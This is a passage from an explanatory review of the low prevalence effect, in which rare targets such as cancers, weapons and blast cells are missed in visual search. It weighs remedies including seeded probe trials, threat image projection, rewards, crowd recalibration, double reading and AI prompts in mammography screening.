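The area would fall, however, if rarity made radiologists stop searching before they reached the tumour. A cancer that a reader never looks at gets the same rating as a healthy case, so it has only an even chance of outranking one. If a reader with an area of 0.92 overlooked a tenth of the cancers this way, her area would drop to about 0.88. Gur's finding is evidence against frequent early stopping among his readers, but a non-significant result cannot rule out a drop of a few hundredths.

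The mammography study suggests the opposite. Its d′ values correspond to areas of about 0.90 in the laboratory and 0.83 in the clinic. Chance could account for the gap, as could the difference between the settings, since Gur's radiologists worked in a laboratory throughout. According to Caruso and colleagues, other laboratory studies with radiologists have also produced conflicting results on how much prevalence affects discrimination and how much it affects the threshold. The evidence that experts become stricter is more consistent than the evidence on whether they also discriminate less well.

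### Practice and aptitude

Experts may owe their skill to practice, or people with a talent for searching may be more likely to become radiologists and screeners. Comparing experts with novices cannot separate these explanations. Papesh, Hout and colleagues (2021), in *Eye movements reflect expertise development in hybrid search*, therefore followed the same people as they improved.

In a hybrid search, people look for any of several targets they have memorised. In this study, research assistants learned 20 categories of object and then searched displays of 32 photographs, each containing zero to three targets. The researchers analysed data from ten people who had completed at least 14 sessions of 200 displays. Some categories appeared as few as four times in a session, and others as many as 32.

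With experience, the searchers became faster and more accurate. They looked directly at fewer objects and for less time, moved their eyes farther between looks, and took in more of the display with each look. Papesh and colleagues conclude that people can learn to use their eyes as experts do.

These changes could help with rare targets, because someone who takes in more of a bag at a glance is less likely to leave part of it unsearched. But Papesh and colleagues did not set out to measure the low prevalence effect, and a general rise in accuracy does not show that the gap between rare and common targets shrank. Even the rarest categories appeared in up to 2% of the displays, and most displays contained a target of some kind, so the searchers had little chance to get used to finding nothing.

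The novices in the lung experiment also improved, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Over 2,000 images, their d′ rose from 3.2 to 4.1. Their false alarm rate fell from 9% in the first session to 2% in the last, while their miss rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Nakashima and colleagues infer that the novices had learned what a healthy lung looks like. They contrast this with an earlier study of people searching for knives in X-rayed baggage, in which practice mainly reduced misses. They suggest that learners need to learn what the target looks like when objects lie jumbled in a bag, and what a normal image looks like when they examine something with a regular structure, such as a lung.

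Knowledge of harmless items can also be useful in baggage screening. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of safe item instead of learning what the threats looked like, and concludes that they could then search simulated baggage effectively. Judging by how the method works, this training might suit rare targets, since a screener sees plenty of safe items every day and may never have seen the weapon she has to find.

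An employer could also select people who are already good at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, by Chad Peltier and Mark Becker, explored this with 141 students at Michigan State University. The students searched sets of 24 letters for a T among Ls drawn to look very similar. They did this once at 50% prevalence and once at 10%, with 27 targets each time. They also took short tests of memory, attention and personality.

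Five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well people searched for rare targets. They were visual working memory (how many items a person can hold in mind), the ability to sustain attention, control over where attention goes, introversion, and accuracy with common targets. Accuracy with common targets was by far the strongest predictor. Its correlation with accuracy for rare targets was 0.67, so it could explain about 45% of the variation by itself. The correlations for memory and the two measures of attention were just under 0.3.

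Accuracy for rare targets also correlated strongly (0.79) with how long people searched before answering "absent". People who did well seem to have had a higher quitting threshold. Peltier and Becker report that their measures predicted more hits without more false alarms, so the successful searchers were not just more willing to say "present".

A test with common targets would be convenient for employers because it would take about a hundred displays, including practice, while a direct test at the prevalence of breast cancer would take thousands. The true correlation may be higher than 0.67, because chance has a large effect on a score based on 27 targets.

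But the test would identify people who find many rare targets, and those people may still do worse when targets are rare. The students' average accuracy, measured as hits minus false alarms, fell from 56% at 50% prevalence to 40% at 10%. A student could rank first in both searches and lose as much accuracy as everyone else. Peltier and Becker also derived their five predictors from the same students whose scores the predictors explain, and such a fit is usually weaker in new people. It is unknown whether the fit would hold among professionals, who have already passed some selection.

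### Expertise across the pooled studies

Caruso and colleagues combined 29 publications on prevalence and found that the shift in the criterion did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. They had expected this because of an earlier meta-analysis.

Only four of the 29 publications behind that result clearly tested professionals: the study of cytologists, two by Nakashima's group, and the one on blood cells. The analysis does not include the studies of mammograms slipped into a clinic or of newly trained airport officers. With so few samples of professionals, it could miss a real difference between experts and novices.

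The professional samples are also hard to combine. In Nakashima's lung experiment, the rare lesions were the dangerous ones, so knowing how serious they were may have hidden an effect of rarity. The comparison with novices also mixes different tasks, since most of the novices searched for things like letters and everyday objects. And because Hedges' g depends on how much people vary, a smaller shift in the experts' criterion can produce the same g if experts vary less than novices.

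It is fairer to compare experts and novices on the same task and to account for how well each group tells targets from non-targets (d′). As the table of invented searchers shows, someone with a higher d′ should raise her criterion less when targets become rarer. The blood-cell study allows a rough check. To minimise their errors when blasts became rarer, the professionals, with a d′ of about 1.5, needed to raise their criterion by about 0.9, and the novices, with a d′ of about 0.6, needed to raise theirs by about 2.2. With feedback, each group made a little over a quarter of the shift it needed.

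On these figures, the professionals reacted to rarity much as the novices did, but missed fewer targets because they could tell the cells apart more easily. This comes from one experiment with 21 professionals, and Nakashima's study of radiologists suggests that a lesion's seriousness can change this pattern. If the pattern holds elsewhere, experts' protection depends on how well they can tell the rare cases from the harmless ones, and they would lose much of that protection when the two look almost the same.

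## Changing what a single searcher sees, is told or is asked

If experience does not remove the low prevalence effect, an employer can try changing the task. Jeremy Wolfe's group tried several changes in seven experiments, published in 2007 as *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, and found that very little helped. Volunteers searched simulated X-ray images of luggage, a harder task than finding tools in the original experiment.

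### Short bursts of common targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the group tried having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly, putting more than one target in a display, and mixing common targets with rare ones.

Mixing in common targets stops people from getting used to finding nothing, but it helped them find a rare target only when the common targets belonged to the same category, for example when people were looking for any tool and one tool appeared often. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of the bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them. Even within a category, the help may be small, because people still missed about half of the rarest tools when Wolfe and colleagues mixed them with common ones in 2005.

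The clearest success came from briefly making targets common and giving feedback. People searched for rare targets without feedback, except during a short block of trials partway through, when half of the displays held a target. After each answer in this block, the image stayed on the screen with any target circled in red, and a message praised them for finding it or told them they had missed it. They then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials but also raised more false alarms.

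That pattern suggests a more lenient criterion. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes people stricter when targets are rare, and it seems to make them more lenient when targets are common. During a burst, people see many targets and learn about the ones they missed. When the feedback stops, they have little reason to become strict again, because nobody tells them that most of their alarms are now false. People don't learn how often they overlook guns from answering more slowly or from seeing irrelevant water bottles, which may be why those changes failed.

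A more lenient criterion can cause many more false alarms. Ben, the invented screener with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1, finds half of the weapons and stops 2.3% of the harmless bags. Suppose a burst lowers his criterion to 0.5. Among 10,000 bags with 100 weapons, he would find about 19 more weapons and stop about 435 more harmless bags. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, but the checkpoint would need enough staff to open the extra bags.

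In the closest test on people who do the job, newly trained airport officers kept some of their improvement after searching a set of bags in which targets were common.

### Probes scattered through the search

A burst interrupts a screener's real work. Employers could instead scatter seeded cases, which have a known answer, among the real ones. Mark Becker and three colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, where they call the seeded cases probes.

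In the first experiment, 102 students at Michigan State University searched displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls drawn to resemble it. Each student searched one block of 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Another block had 250 ordinary displays at the same prevalence, plus 50 extra ones with feedback. For 52 students, the extra displays came together as a burst halfway through the block, and half of them contained a T. For the other 50 students, the extra displays were probes scattered at random, and all of them contained a T. After a student answered a probe, a red circle marked the T for three seconds.

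The analysis covered only the ordinary displays. The students found more of the Ts in the block with extra displays (p < .001), and the gain did not differ reliably between bursts and probes. They also took longer to answer "absent", averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition and did not change reliably.

Adding 50 probes to the 250 ordinary displays raised the overall prevalence of Ts to 25%, and two out of three Ts were in probes. The burst raised overall prevalence only to about 17%.

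#### Probes help people find what they resemble

Real screeners look for many things, so Becker's group ran a second experiment to test whether probes for one target help people find another. They asked 160 students to look for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the group varied how many of the 50 probes contained each one.

| Share of probes containing the target | Gain in hits for that target, in standard deviations |
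|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only Ts in the probes became better at finding Ts but not Os. They also became slower to answer "absent", as in the first experiment. If searching for longer had caused the improvement, they should have found more Os too.

A third experiment, which tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 letters, suggested an explanation. One of the two targets appeared in 80% of the probes. The students' hit rate rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them. On displays without a target, they looked at about as many letters with probes (16.8) as without (16.5). But they looked first at letters that resembled the frequent probe target, and this preference lasted for about their first 12 looks.

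Becker's group also separated misses where the student never looked at the target from misses where the student looked at it but didn't report it. The first kind fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target, which accounts for about 70% of the gain in hits. The second kind did not change reliably. The probes therefore seem to have worked mainly by guiding people's eyes to the right shapes earlier.

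This creates a problem for anyone who chooses the probes. A searcher who examines only 17 of 24 letters, starting with the round ones, may never get to a T. The students got no better at finding targets that the probes left out, though they did not get reliably worse. At a checkpoint, probes that mostly show guns might do little to help screeners find explosives.

Becker and colleagues hope that using varied weapons as probes could remind screeners of the whole category and so help them find every kind of weapon. The experiments with knives and gas cans raise some doubt, because they suggest that varied probes might help least with the unusual objects that people already miss most. Nobody has tested this with probes.

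#### Do probes need feedback?

Probes could work either by making targets seem more common or by telling people about their mistakes. In a fourth experiment, 81 students searched for Ts and Os with probes that either came with feedback or looked like ordinary displays. Again, one target appeared in 80% of the probes. The average hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and feedback did not reliably change the size of the gain.

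Hits rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequent probe target, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the less frequent one, a rise that could be chance. When Becker's group looked separately at students who got feedback and students who didn't, feedback seemed to help with the less frequent target, while students without it gained nothing on that target. One possible reason is that people miss about 30% of the probes, and a target they miss can't make them think targets are common unless feedback shows it to them.

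Students who received feedback also found more of the targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0% for the others. Becker's group takes this as a sign that feedback improves motivation. But the advantage did not differ reliably between the block with probes and the one without. It may have carried over from one block to the other, or the students in that group may have been better searchers anyway.

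An organisation that seeds cases should still tell people afterwards which ones they missed, since this takes little effort and may help them find the rarest targets.

#### Two explanations for the same remedy

Wolfe's group and Becker's group explain the improvement differently. In the 2007 results from Wolfe's group, hits and false alarms rose together, as they would if people needed less evidence to report a weapon. In the 2026 results from Becker's group, hits rose without a measurable increase in false alarms, and the group concluded that people had become better at finding the target rather than more willing to report one.

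The absence of extra false alarms is, by itself, weak evidence for guidance. Suppose a student starts with 68.0% hits and 1% false alarms. If she reaches 75.6% hits only by becoming more lenient, her false alarm rate rises to about 1.8%. That is about one extra false alarm in the 120 ordinary displays without a target, which the experiment could easily have missed. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or the criterion. The eye movements are better evidence.

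Each group may be right about its own task. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it, so many misses happen because people never look there. A knife seen edge-on under a laptop can be hard to recognise even then, so misses there can depend more on the searcher's criterion. Probes in real baggage might therefore increase false alarms, as the bursts did.

Students searched at 10% prevalence with and without probes, but never at 50%. The experiments therefore show that probes help people find rare targets, but not how much of the low prevalence effect probes remove.

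Probes would also add work. At the rate in the first experiment, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have to read another 1,000 with known cancers. The proportion of cancers among the mammograms she reads would rise from about 0.4% to 17%, and she might soon recognise that many of them are tests. Lower rates would add less work, but the benefit at those rates is unknown. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported that inserting catch trials did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

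### Fictitious threats in real bags

Airports have used a form of seeding for years. Threat image projection is software that inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer screens the bag as usual, and if she reports the weapon, the software immediately shows her that it was fictitious. Many countries require airports to use such software.

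Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe several purposes of projecting threats. Projected threats make targets more common, which should counteract officers' reluctance to report a target when targets are rare. They give officers frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. They also let the employer measure each officer's hit rate. In the United States, an officer whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

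The method avoids the main drawback of extra mammograms, because the threat appears in a bag that the officer has to examine anyway. It could also correct the lopsided feedback at checkpoints, because officers would learn about misses as well as false alarms if the system flagged the projections they missed.

But there is little public evidence on whether the system helps officers find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole's group in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Officers also said that it made the work more engaging. However, airports that adopt a new system early may differ from others in training, staffing or equipment, and the gain could also be due to higher motivation rather than higher prevalence.

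Independent researchers cannot easily determine whether projected threats improve screening, because the American performance data are classified. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office urged the Transportation Security Administration to ensure that its testing data were complete and to use them fully to improve training and operations. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure suggests plenty of room for improvement, but it does not show whether projected threats help.

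An officer's score on projected threats can also differ from her hit rate for real ones. She may learn to spot projections if they look slightly artificial, or remember the pictures if they come from a small library. This is why Riz à Porta's title question matters. The experiments with Ts and Os also suggest that officers will improve mainly on threats that resemble the projected ones. Researchers who study the system have argued that its benefit may depend on which images it uses, how often they appear and what feedback officers get after a miss.

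### Asking which object looks most like the target

An experimenter can also change the question without adding targets. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) told people to pick the object in each display that was most similar to the target, whether or not a target was there, which they call similarity search. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people who received the usual instructions showed a strong low prevalence effect. The researchers could not detect the effect with similarity search, although the displays were the same and nobody had any training.

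This should work for three reasons. People never answer "absent", so that answer cannot become a habit. They cannot finish without choosing an object, so they have to compare the objects at least well enough to pick one. Most importantly, they do not need a criterion, because a faint suspicion that an object is a gun is enough to pick it if everything else in the bag looks less like one.

The drawback is that people pick something every time. If 1,000 bags held ten weapons in total, a screener would point to at least 990 harmless objects, and someone would still have to decide which of the 1,000 picks were weapons.

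In 2025 Gillies and Kosovicheva tested whether the same searcher could make that decision. According to Becker and colleagues, people first picked the object most similar to a target and then said whether it was one. The low prevalence effect came back in the second answer.

Signal detection theory would predict this, because choosing an object does not make targets any more common. If one bag in a hundred holds a weapon, at most one pick in a hundred is a weapon, so anyone who wants to avoid mistakes should be as strict about the picks as about the bags. Similarity search may still prevent misses that happen because people stop looking too soon, but they must later judge the object they picked, and rarity still makes that judgement strict.

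A less direct way to make people search more thoroughly left the low prevalence effect the same size. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, mixed a search for Ts among Ls with a separate task in which people judged whether the larger or the smaller of two numbers was odd or even. They expected attention to the smaller number to encourage a closer search. People did look at more places in the display after attending to the smaller number than after attending to the larger one.

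### Making rare targets worth more

Another possible remedy is to pay people for finding rare targets. According to the formula for the best criterion, the criterion should fall as a miss becomes worse, so a large enough payment should make people report more of these targets, if they respond to incentives as the formula assumes.

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona reported in 2009 that people rewarded for correct answers and penalised for misses found rare targets about as well as common ones once the reward was high enough. In more complex displays, Navalpakkam's group found that people combined the value and the prevalence of targets much as an ideal searcher would. Later studies by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist contradicted the finding that reward restores detection.

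Those studies mostly used one target at a time. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent wanted a task closer to checkpoint screening, where officers look for common water bottles and rare guns at once. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, they asked 36 people online in each experiment to keep three possible targets in mind and search under a time limit. Some experiments rewarded people with points towards a £25 lottery. The rarer targets were worth more points in one of these, and all three were worth the same in another.

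People found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets were worth more. Reward reduced the low prevalence effect but didn't remove it, and prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. The reward was small and came only as a better chance in a lottery, so larger sums might reduce the effect further.

Time may matter too. In a separate task by Wolfe's group, people collected targets from a display for as long as they liked, and they preferred the most valuable ones even when those were rare. Hadjipanayi and colleagues point out that this gave people time to be selective. A screener with a queue has less time to do that.

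It would also be hard to pay professionals this way, because their employer often does not know which real targets they missed, and a bonus for every alarm would encourage false alarms. Seeded cases would solve part of the problem, because the employer knows the answers to those. No study described here has combined such payments with seeded cases.

### Telling people they miss too much

Researchers have also lowered people's criterion for reporting a target by deceiving them. In 2012, Schwark's group gave mostly accurate feedback in a letter search, but on 20% of the displays without a target they told people that they had missed one. People then missed fewer real targets and raised more false alarms. This fits the idea that people try to balance their misses against their false alarms, since believing they had missed more targets would make them readier to report one. But the group also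 awarded points for correct answers and deducted them for errors, so the false feedback was not the only influence on people's responses.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota left out the points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Sixty people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. The experimenters had added the cancers to normal images and made sure that novices could recognise them. After each of the first four sets of images, they told 20 participants that most people miss 20% of cancers but that these participants were missing about 40%. They told another 20 participants that their own miss rate was only about 16.5%. The other 20 received no feedback.

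People told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than those told nothing, by about 1.6 standard deviations, but raised more false alarms, by about 1.3. They also spent longer on images without a cancer, and their d′ was no better. Being told they were doing well made no difference.

The bad news may have worked simply because people who believe they are missing cancers flag more doubtful shapes. It does not seem to have made participants feel more motivated. Of the three groups, those who heard the bad news reported the least effort and motivation afterwards, and those who were praised reported the most.

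Kunar's group then tried to reduce both kinds of error. They told 20 new participants that they missed too many cancers and made too many errors on images without cancer. Compared with 20 others who received no feedback, these participants raised more false alarms and did not miss reliably fewer cancers. The extra false alarms are odd, but the phrase "error rates for absent trials" in the feedback may have confused participants, since a novice could take it to mean cancers she had wrongly called absent.

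A hospital could hardly use false feedback for long, because radiologists who discovered the deception would stop believing all their feedback, including the accurate part. Seeded cases allow honest feedback, since a radiologist can learn how many of the known cancers she missed.

#### Appeals to conscience

Kunar's group also tried to improve performance without deceiving the searchers. Before searching for a T among Ls at 4% prevalence, 20 people read that finding rare targets matters in medicine and security, and signed a pledge to do their best. They missed fewer Ts than 20 people who signed nothing, and their d′ was higher. The same pledge made no reliable difference in the mammogram task. The group suggests that people looking for cancer already want to do well.

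A final experiment in the series makes that explanation less convincing. Before searching the mammograms, 20 people read a passage that stressed the harm of missed cancers and said their efforts might help save lives. Another 20 read a neutral description of screening. Those who read the emotional passage missed fewer cancers and took longer to answer "absent", with no reliable increase in false alarms. So people searching mammograms could still be persuaded to do better, even though the pledge had not helped.

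With 20 people in each group and 20 cancers per person, these differences may not replicate. Other attempts to persuade people have had little success. Novices in an earlier study by Rich's group still missed many rare targets after hearing how important the targets were, and a warning about the low prevalence effect did not reliably help drivers find road hazards. Professionals also already know how much a miss matters.

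Watching people is another way to make them careful. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki (2015) expected that a camera would make searchers less reluctant to report a target. According to Becker and colleagues, filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low prevalence effect. An employer might still welcome the extra hits, even if the gap in detection between rare and common targets stays the same.

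### How the remedies compare

Most of these remedies have been tried only on students or other members of the public. Seeded cases have the best combination of evidence and practicality, but there is little public data from airports, their largest real-world use.

| Remedy | Gain in hits | Cost | Tested on professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets with feedback | Higher in baggage and letter searches | More false alarms in baggage; time for the extra cases | Partly: newly trained officers improved after a set with common targets |
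| Scattered probes | About 6 to 8 percentage points in two letter searches | No measurable rise in false alarms; one extra case for every five real ones in the first experiment; up to 8% longer on displays without a target | No |
| Threat image projection | Higher at airports that adopted it, according to research by Catchpole's group; size unclear | Effect on false alarms unclear; little extra work per bag | Yes, in daily use, but performance data are classified |
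| Similarity search alone | No low prevalence effect detected | An object picked in every case, nearly all of them harmless | No |
| Similarity search, then a yes-or-no decision | The effect returned | Two answers for every case | No |
| Higher rewards for rare targets | Fewer misses than with equal rewards, but earlier studies conflict | Payment; requires known answers | No |
| Falsely high reported miss rates | Higher in letter and mammogram searches | More false alarms; depends on deception | No |
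| A signed pledge | Higher in a letter search, no reliable gain with mammograms | Almost none | No |
| Stressing the medical stakes | Higher in one mammogram experiment | Longer searches; no reliable rise in false alarms | No |

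## Adding a second reader, a crowd or a machine

If one person keeps missing rare targets, an employer can have more people look at each case. This helps only if they don't all miss the same targets. The employer also needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision, and a rule that works well for common targets can work badly for rare ones.

### When a majority misses more than one person

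Companies that collect labels for training AI systems often ask several people about each image and accept the majority's answer. Epping and colleagues tested this rule on the students' answers from Trueblood's blood-cell experiments. For each image, they drew seven answers at random and took the majority answer. They repeated this 100 times.

In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors than a single student. At 10% prevalence, however, students working alone missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the majority's miss rate rose as the group grew to three, five and seven students, although false alarms fell.

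This happens because a majority amplifies whichever answer is more likely for one reader. Suppose three readers work independently and each finds a target with probability p. The chance that at least two of them find it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority finds 78% of the targets if p is 0.7, but 48% if p is 0.489, as it was for the students. The employer could instead report a target whenever any reader reports one. This rule misses a target only if all three readers miss it, so it finds 1 − (1 − p)³ of the targets, or 87% if p is 0.489.

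The table adds false alarms, on the invented assumption that each reader raises one on 10% of the healthy cells.

| Rule | Blasts found | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 49% | 10% | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Majority of three | 48% | 3% | 1.87 | 0.98 |
| Any of three | 87% | 27% | 1.72 | −0.25 |

Three independent readers supply more evidence than one, so d′ rises under both the majority rule and the any-reader rule. But the majority rule makes the group stricter than its members, while the any-reader rule makes it more lenient. The any-reader rule therefore helps correct the group's decisions when rarity has made its members too strict.

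Among 1,000 cells, 100 of them blasts, the any-reader rule finds about 38 more blasts than one reader does but also raises about 154 more false alarms. The rule is worth using if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. If only ten of the 1,000 cells were blasts, a miss would have to be more than about 45 times as bad.

Shared bias hurts both rules in two ways. First, when failures are rare, all the readers become less willing to report one. If this lowers each reader's hit rate from 70% to 49%, the combined hit rate falls from 78% to 48% under the majority rule, but only from 97% to 87% under the any-reader rule.

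Second, readers may miss the same targets. Suppose half of the blasts look typical, so each reader finds 80% of them, and the other half look healthy, so each reader finds only 18%. One reader still finds 49% overall, and so does a majority of the three, but under the any-reader rule they find 72% instead of 87%. If all three readers missed the same blasts, they would find 49% under every rule.

### Correcting a crowd's labels

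Epping's group then tried to correct the crowd's answers in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, the app that Wolfe used for his skin-lesion study. The 290 users judged images of blood cells and competed for prizes of up to $30. Two-thirds of the images represented a company's unlabelled data. Users received no feedback on these images, one in five of which showed a blast. The other third were seeded cases with feedback, and only answers on these cases determined the prizes.

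The experimenters set the share of blasts among the seeded cases at either 20% or 50%. They asked some users for a yes or no answer and others for the probability of a blast. The 50% setting also raised the prevalence across all the cases a user saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

When blasts made up 20% of the seeded cases, individual users missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. When blasts made up half of the seeded cases, users missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. Bursts of common targets produced the same trade-off in baggage searches.

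Asking for probabilities did little for individuals but helped the crowd. Epping and colleagues averaged nine answers for each image and counted an average above 50% as a blast. When blasts made up 20% of the seeded cases, crowds that answered yes or no missed 28% of the blasts, and crowds that gave probabilities missed far fewer. Averaging probabilities takes into account how sure each person is, which a yes-or-no vote ignores. If four people are 90% sure that a cell is a blast and five think there is a 40% chance, the vote is five to four against a blast, but the average is 62%, which counts as a blast.

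Probabilities can also be corrected afterwards, a step called recalibration. The group used the seeded cases to fit a function that turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p):

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here α widens or narrows the differences between answers, and β moves all of them up or down. With invented values of 1 for α and 1.7 for β, a stated 35% becomes 75% and a stated 5% becomes 22%, so doubtful cases cross the 50% line while clear negatives stay below it.

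With blasts in 20% of the seeded cases, correcting each user separately raised individual misses to about 60%, with false alarms at about 3%. This is probably because a person who finds blasts hard to recognise, and knows that only one cell in five is a blast, should seldom be more than 50% sure of one. Averaging these cautious answers helped little, and the crowd still missed about 55% of blasts. Yet roughly three-quarters of the cells that one such crowd rated 29% to 43% likely to be blasts were blasts.

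A second correction, fitted to the crowd's averages, cut the misses to about 9% and left false alarms at about 3%. The averages had already distinguished blasts from healthy cells quite well, but the 50% cut-off was too strict for them. An employer who collects only yes-or-no answers cannot make this correction as easily.

Fitting the function would be harder with very rare targets. In this condition the experimenters had 580 seeded images, 116 of them blasts. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a set of that size would contain about three targets, too few to do this reliably. Adding more targets would solve that problem, but the employer would then have to adjust the correction for the difference in prevalence.

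The errors in the labels also partly carried over into AI models. Epping's group trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the true answers. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels with 28% misses missed 24% of the blasts. Classifiers missed fewer when the labels came from users whose seeded cases were half blasts. Among the classifiers trained on the other users' labels, those trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest.

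Epping and colleagues recommend keeping one set of seeded cases at the real prevalence to measure performance and another, which can contain more targets, to give feedback.

### Two radiologists for each mammogram

Breast-screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. In a programme that finds about five cancers per 1,000 with two readers, that is a gain of roughly a tenth.

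If two readers each found 70% of the cancers and their misses were independent, they would find 91% between them. The real gain is probably smaller because radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, just as pairs of searchers in Wolfe's 2007 baggage experiments tended to miss the same targets. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70–72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

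The rules for combining answers also matter. At Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, a third radiologist decides when the first two disagree. This majority rule is strict because two radiologists have to suspect a cancer. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, which makes their answers less independent. Difficult cases there can go to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

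The meta-analysis shows that a second reader finds some extra cancers, but not that double reading reduces the low prevalence effect. Both radiologists read the same mostly healthy mammograms, so the rarity of cancer should make both of them less willing to report it.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Weijia Chen and Piers Howe of the University of Melbourne asked whether seeded cases would be a better use of the second reader's time. Under one protocol, two observers searched each image and a third person settled disagreements. Under the other, one observer searched each image and used the time saved for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. The catch trials raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Observers knew why the extra images were there, as radiologists would.

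In the first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background and the decoy was an L. In the second, the target was a disc with a fuzzy edge, a crude imitation of a malignant tumour, and the decoy had a sharp edge. Catch trials probably raised the hit rate in both experiments, with odds of about nine to one. But in the second, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against trying catch trials in a clinic as a replacement for double reading.

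That advice rests on experiments with seven pairs of observers each, mostly students. The comparison also put catch trials at a disadvantage. Under double reading, any two of three people could confirm a target. Under the catch-trial protocol, the single observer had to find it first, and then at least one of two reviewers had to agree. If each person independently found 70% of the targets, double reading would find 78% and the catch-trial protocol 64%. Catch trials therefore had to improve the observers' performance considerably to match double reading.

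The workloads also differed. In the first experiment, observers took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent" with catch trials and 13.5 seconds without them. Catch trials made people more willing to report a rare target. A second reader can help tell targets from things that resemble them, but there was little sign that catch trials did.

### Machines as readers and prompters

A machine could be a useful second reader because it might miss different cancers from the ones people miss. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which an AI system replaced one of two radiologists. One radiologist and the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

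The same trial tested the machine as a third reader. A high enough risk score sent the mammogram to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither of the first two readers had flagged it. This is the any-reader rule with a human check on the false alarms. The radiologists did not see the machine's results during their first reading, so the machine could not influence which cancers they noticed.

More often, hospitals use software as a prompt, marking suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. According to Lång's group, older systems increased false alarms and costs too much to justify their use in screening. Newer systems look better. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme with one reader per mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI prompts and 5.01 without them, and did not recall significantly more women for further tests.

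The danger is that people search less carefully where the machine flags nothing. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 people from a university panel to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the experimenters had added. A message beside the image flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and also 90 of the 270 normal mammograms. Some participants saw a message only on flagged images, while others saw a verdict on every image. The wording was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely").

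Overall, people missed more of the cancers that the machine had not flagged, and they raised more false alarms on the normal images that it had flagged. The gap in misses was larger when every image carried a verdict, which suggests that an explicit "no cancer" discourages search more than no verdict does. The gap was also larger when the wording was definite.

The exception among the four groups was the one that saw "Cancer Likely" on some images and nothing on the rest. People in this group missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on some images and nothing on the rest missed the fewest cancers overall, so Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that arrangement in clinics.

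Part of this reliance on the machine is reasonable. Of the 110 flagged images, 20 held a cancer, a prevalence of 18%. Of the 190 unflagged ones, ten did, or about 5%. The prompts therefore divide the images into two groups with different prevalences, and a reader who wants to avoid errors should require stronger evidence before reporting a cancer in the unflagged group. For a reader with a d′ of 2, the formula for the best criterion gives a difference of about 0.7 between the groups. The low prevalence effect then makes the reader more likely to miss the cancers that the machine has also missed.

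The experiment had no group that worked without software, so it cannot show how many of the unmarked cancers people would have found unaided. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier experiments that included such a group. In those, people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

### Letting a machine choose what people see

A machine can also sort the cases before anyone looks and pass on only the suspicious ones. This enriches the cases without adding artificial targets, because the person sees fewer healthy cases for each real cancer. But nobody will find a cancer that the machine leaves out.

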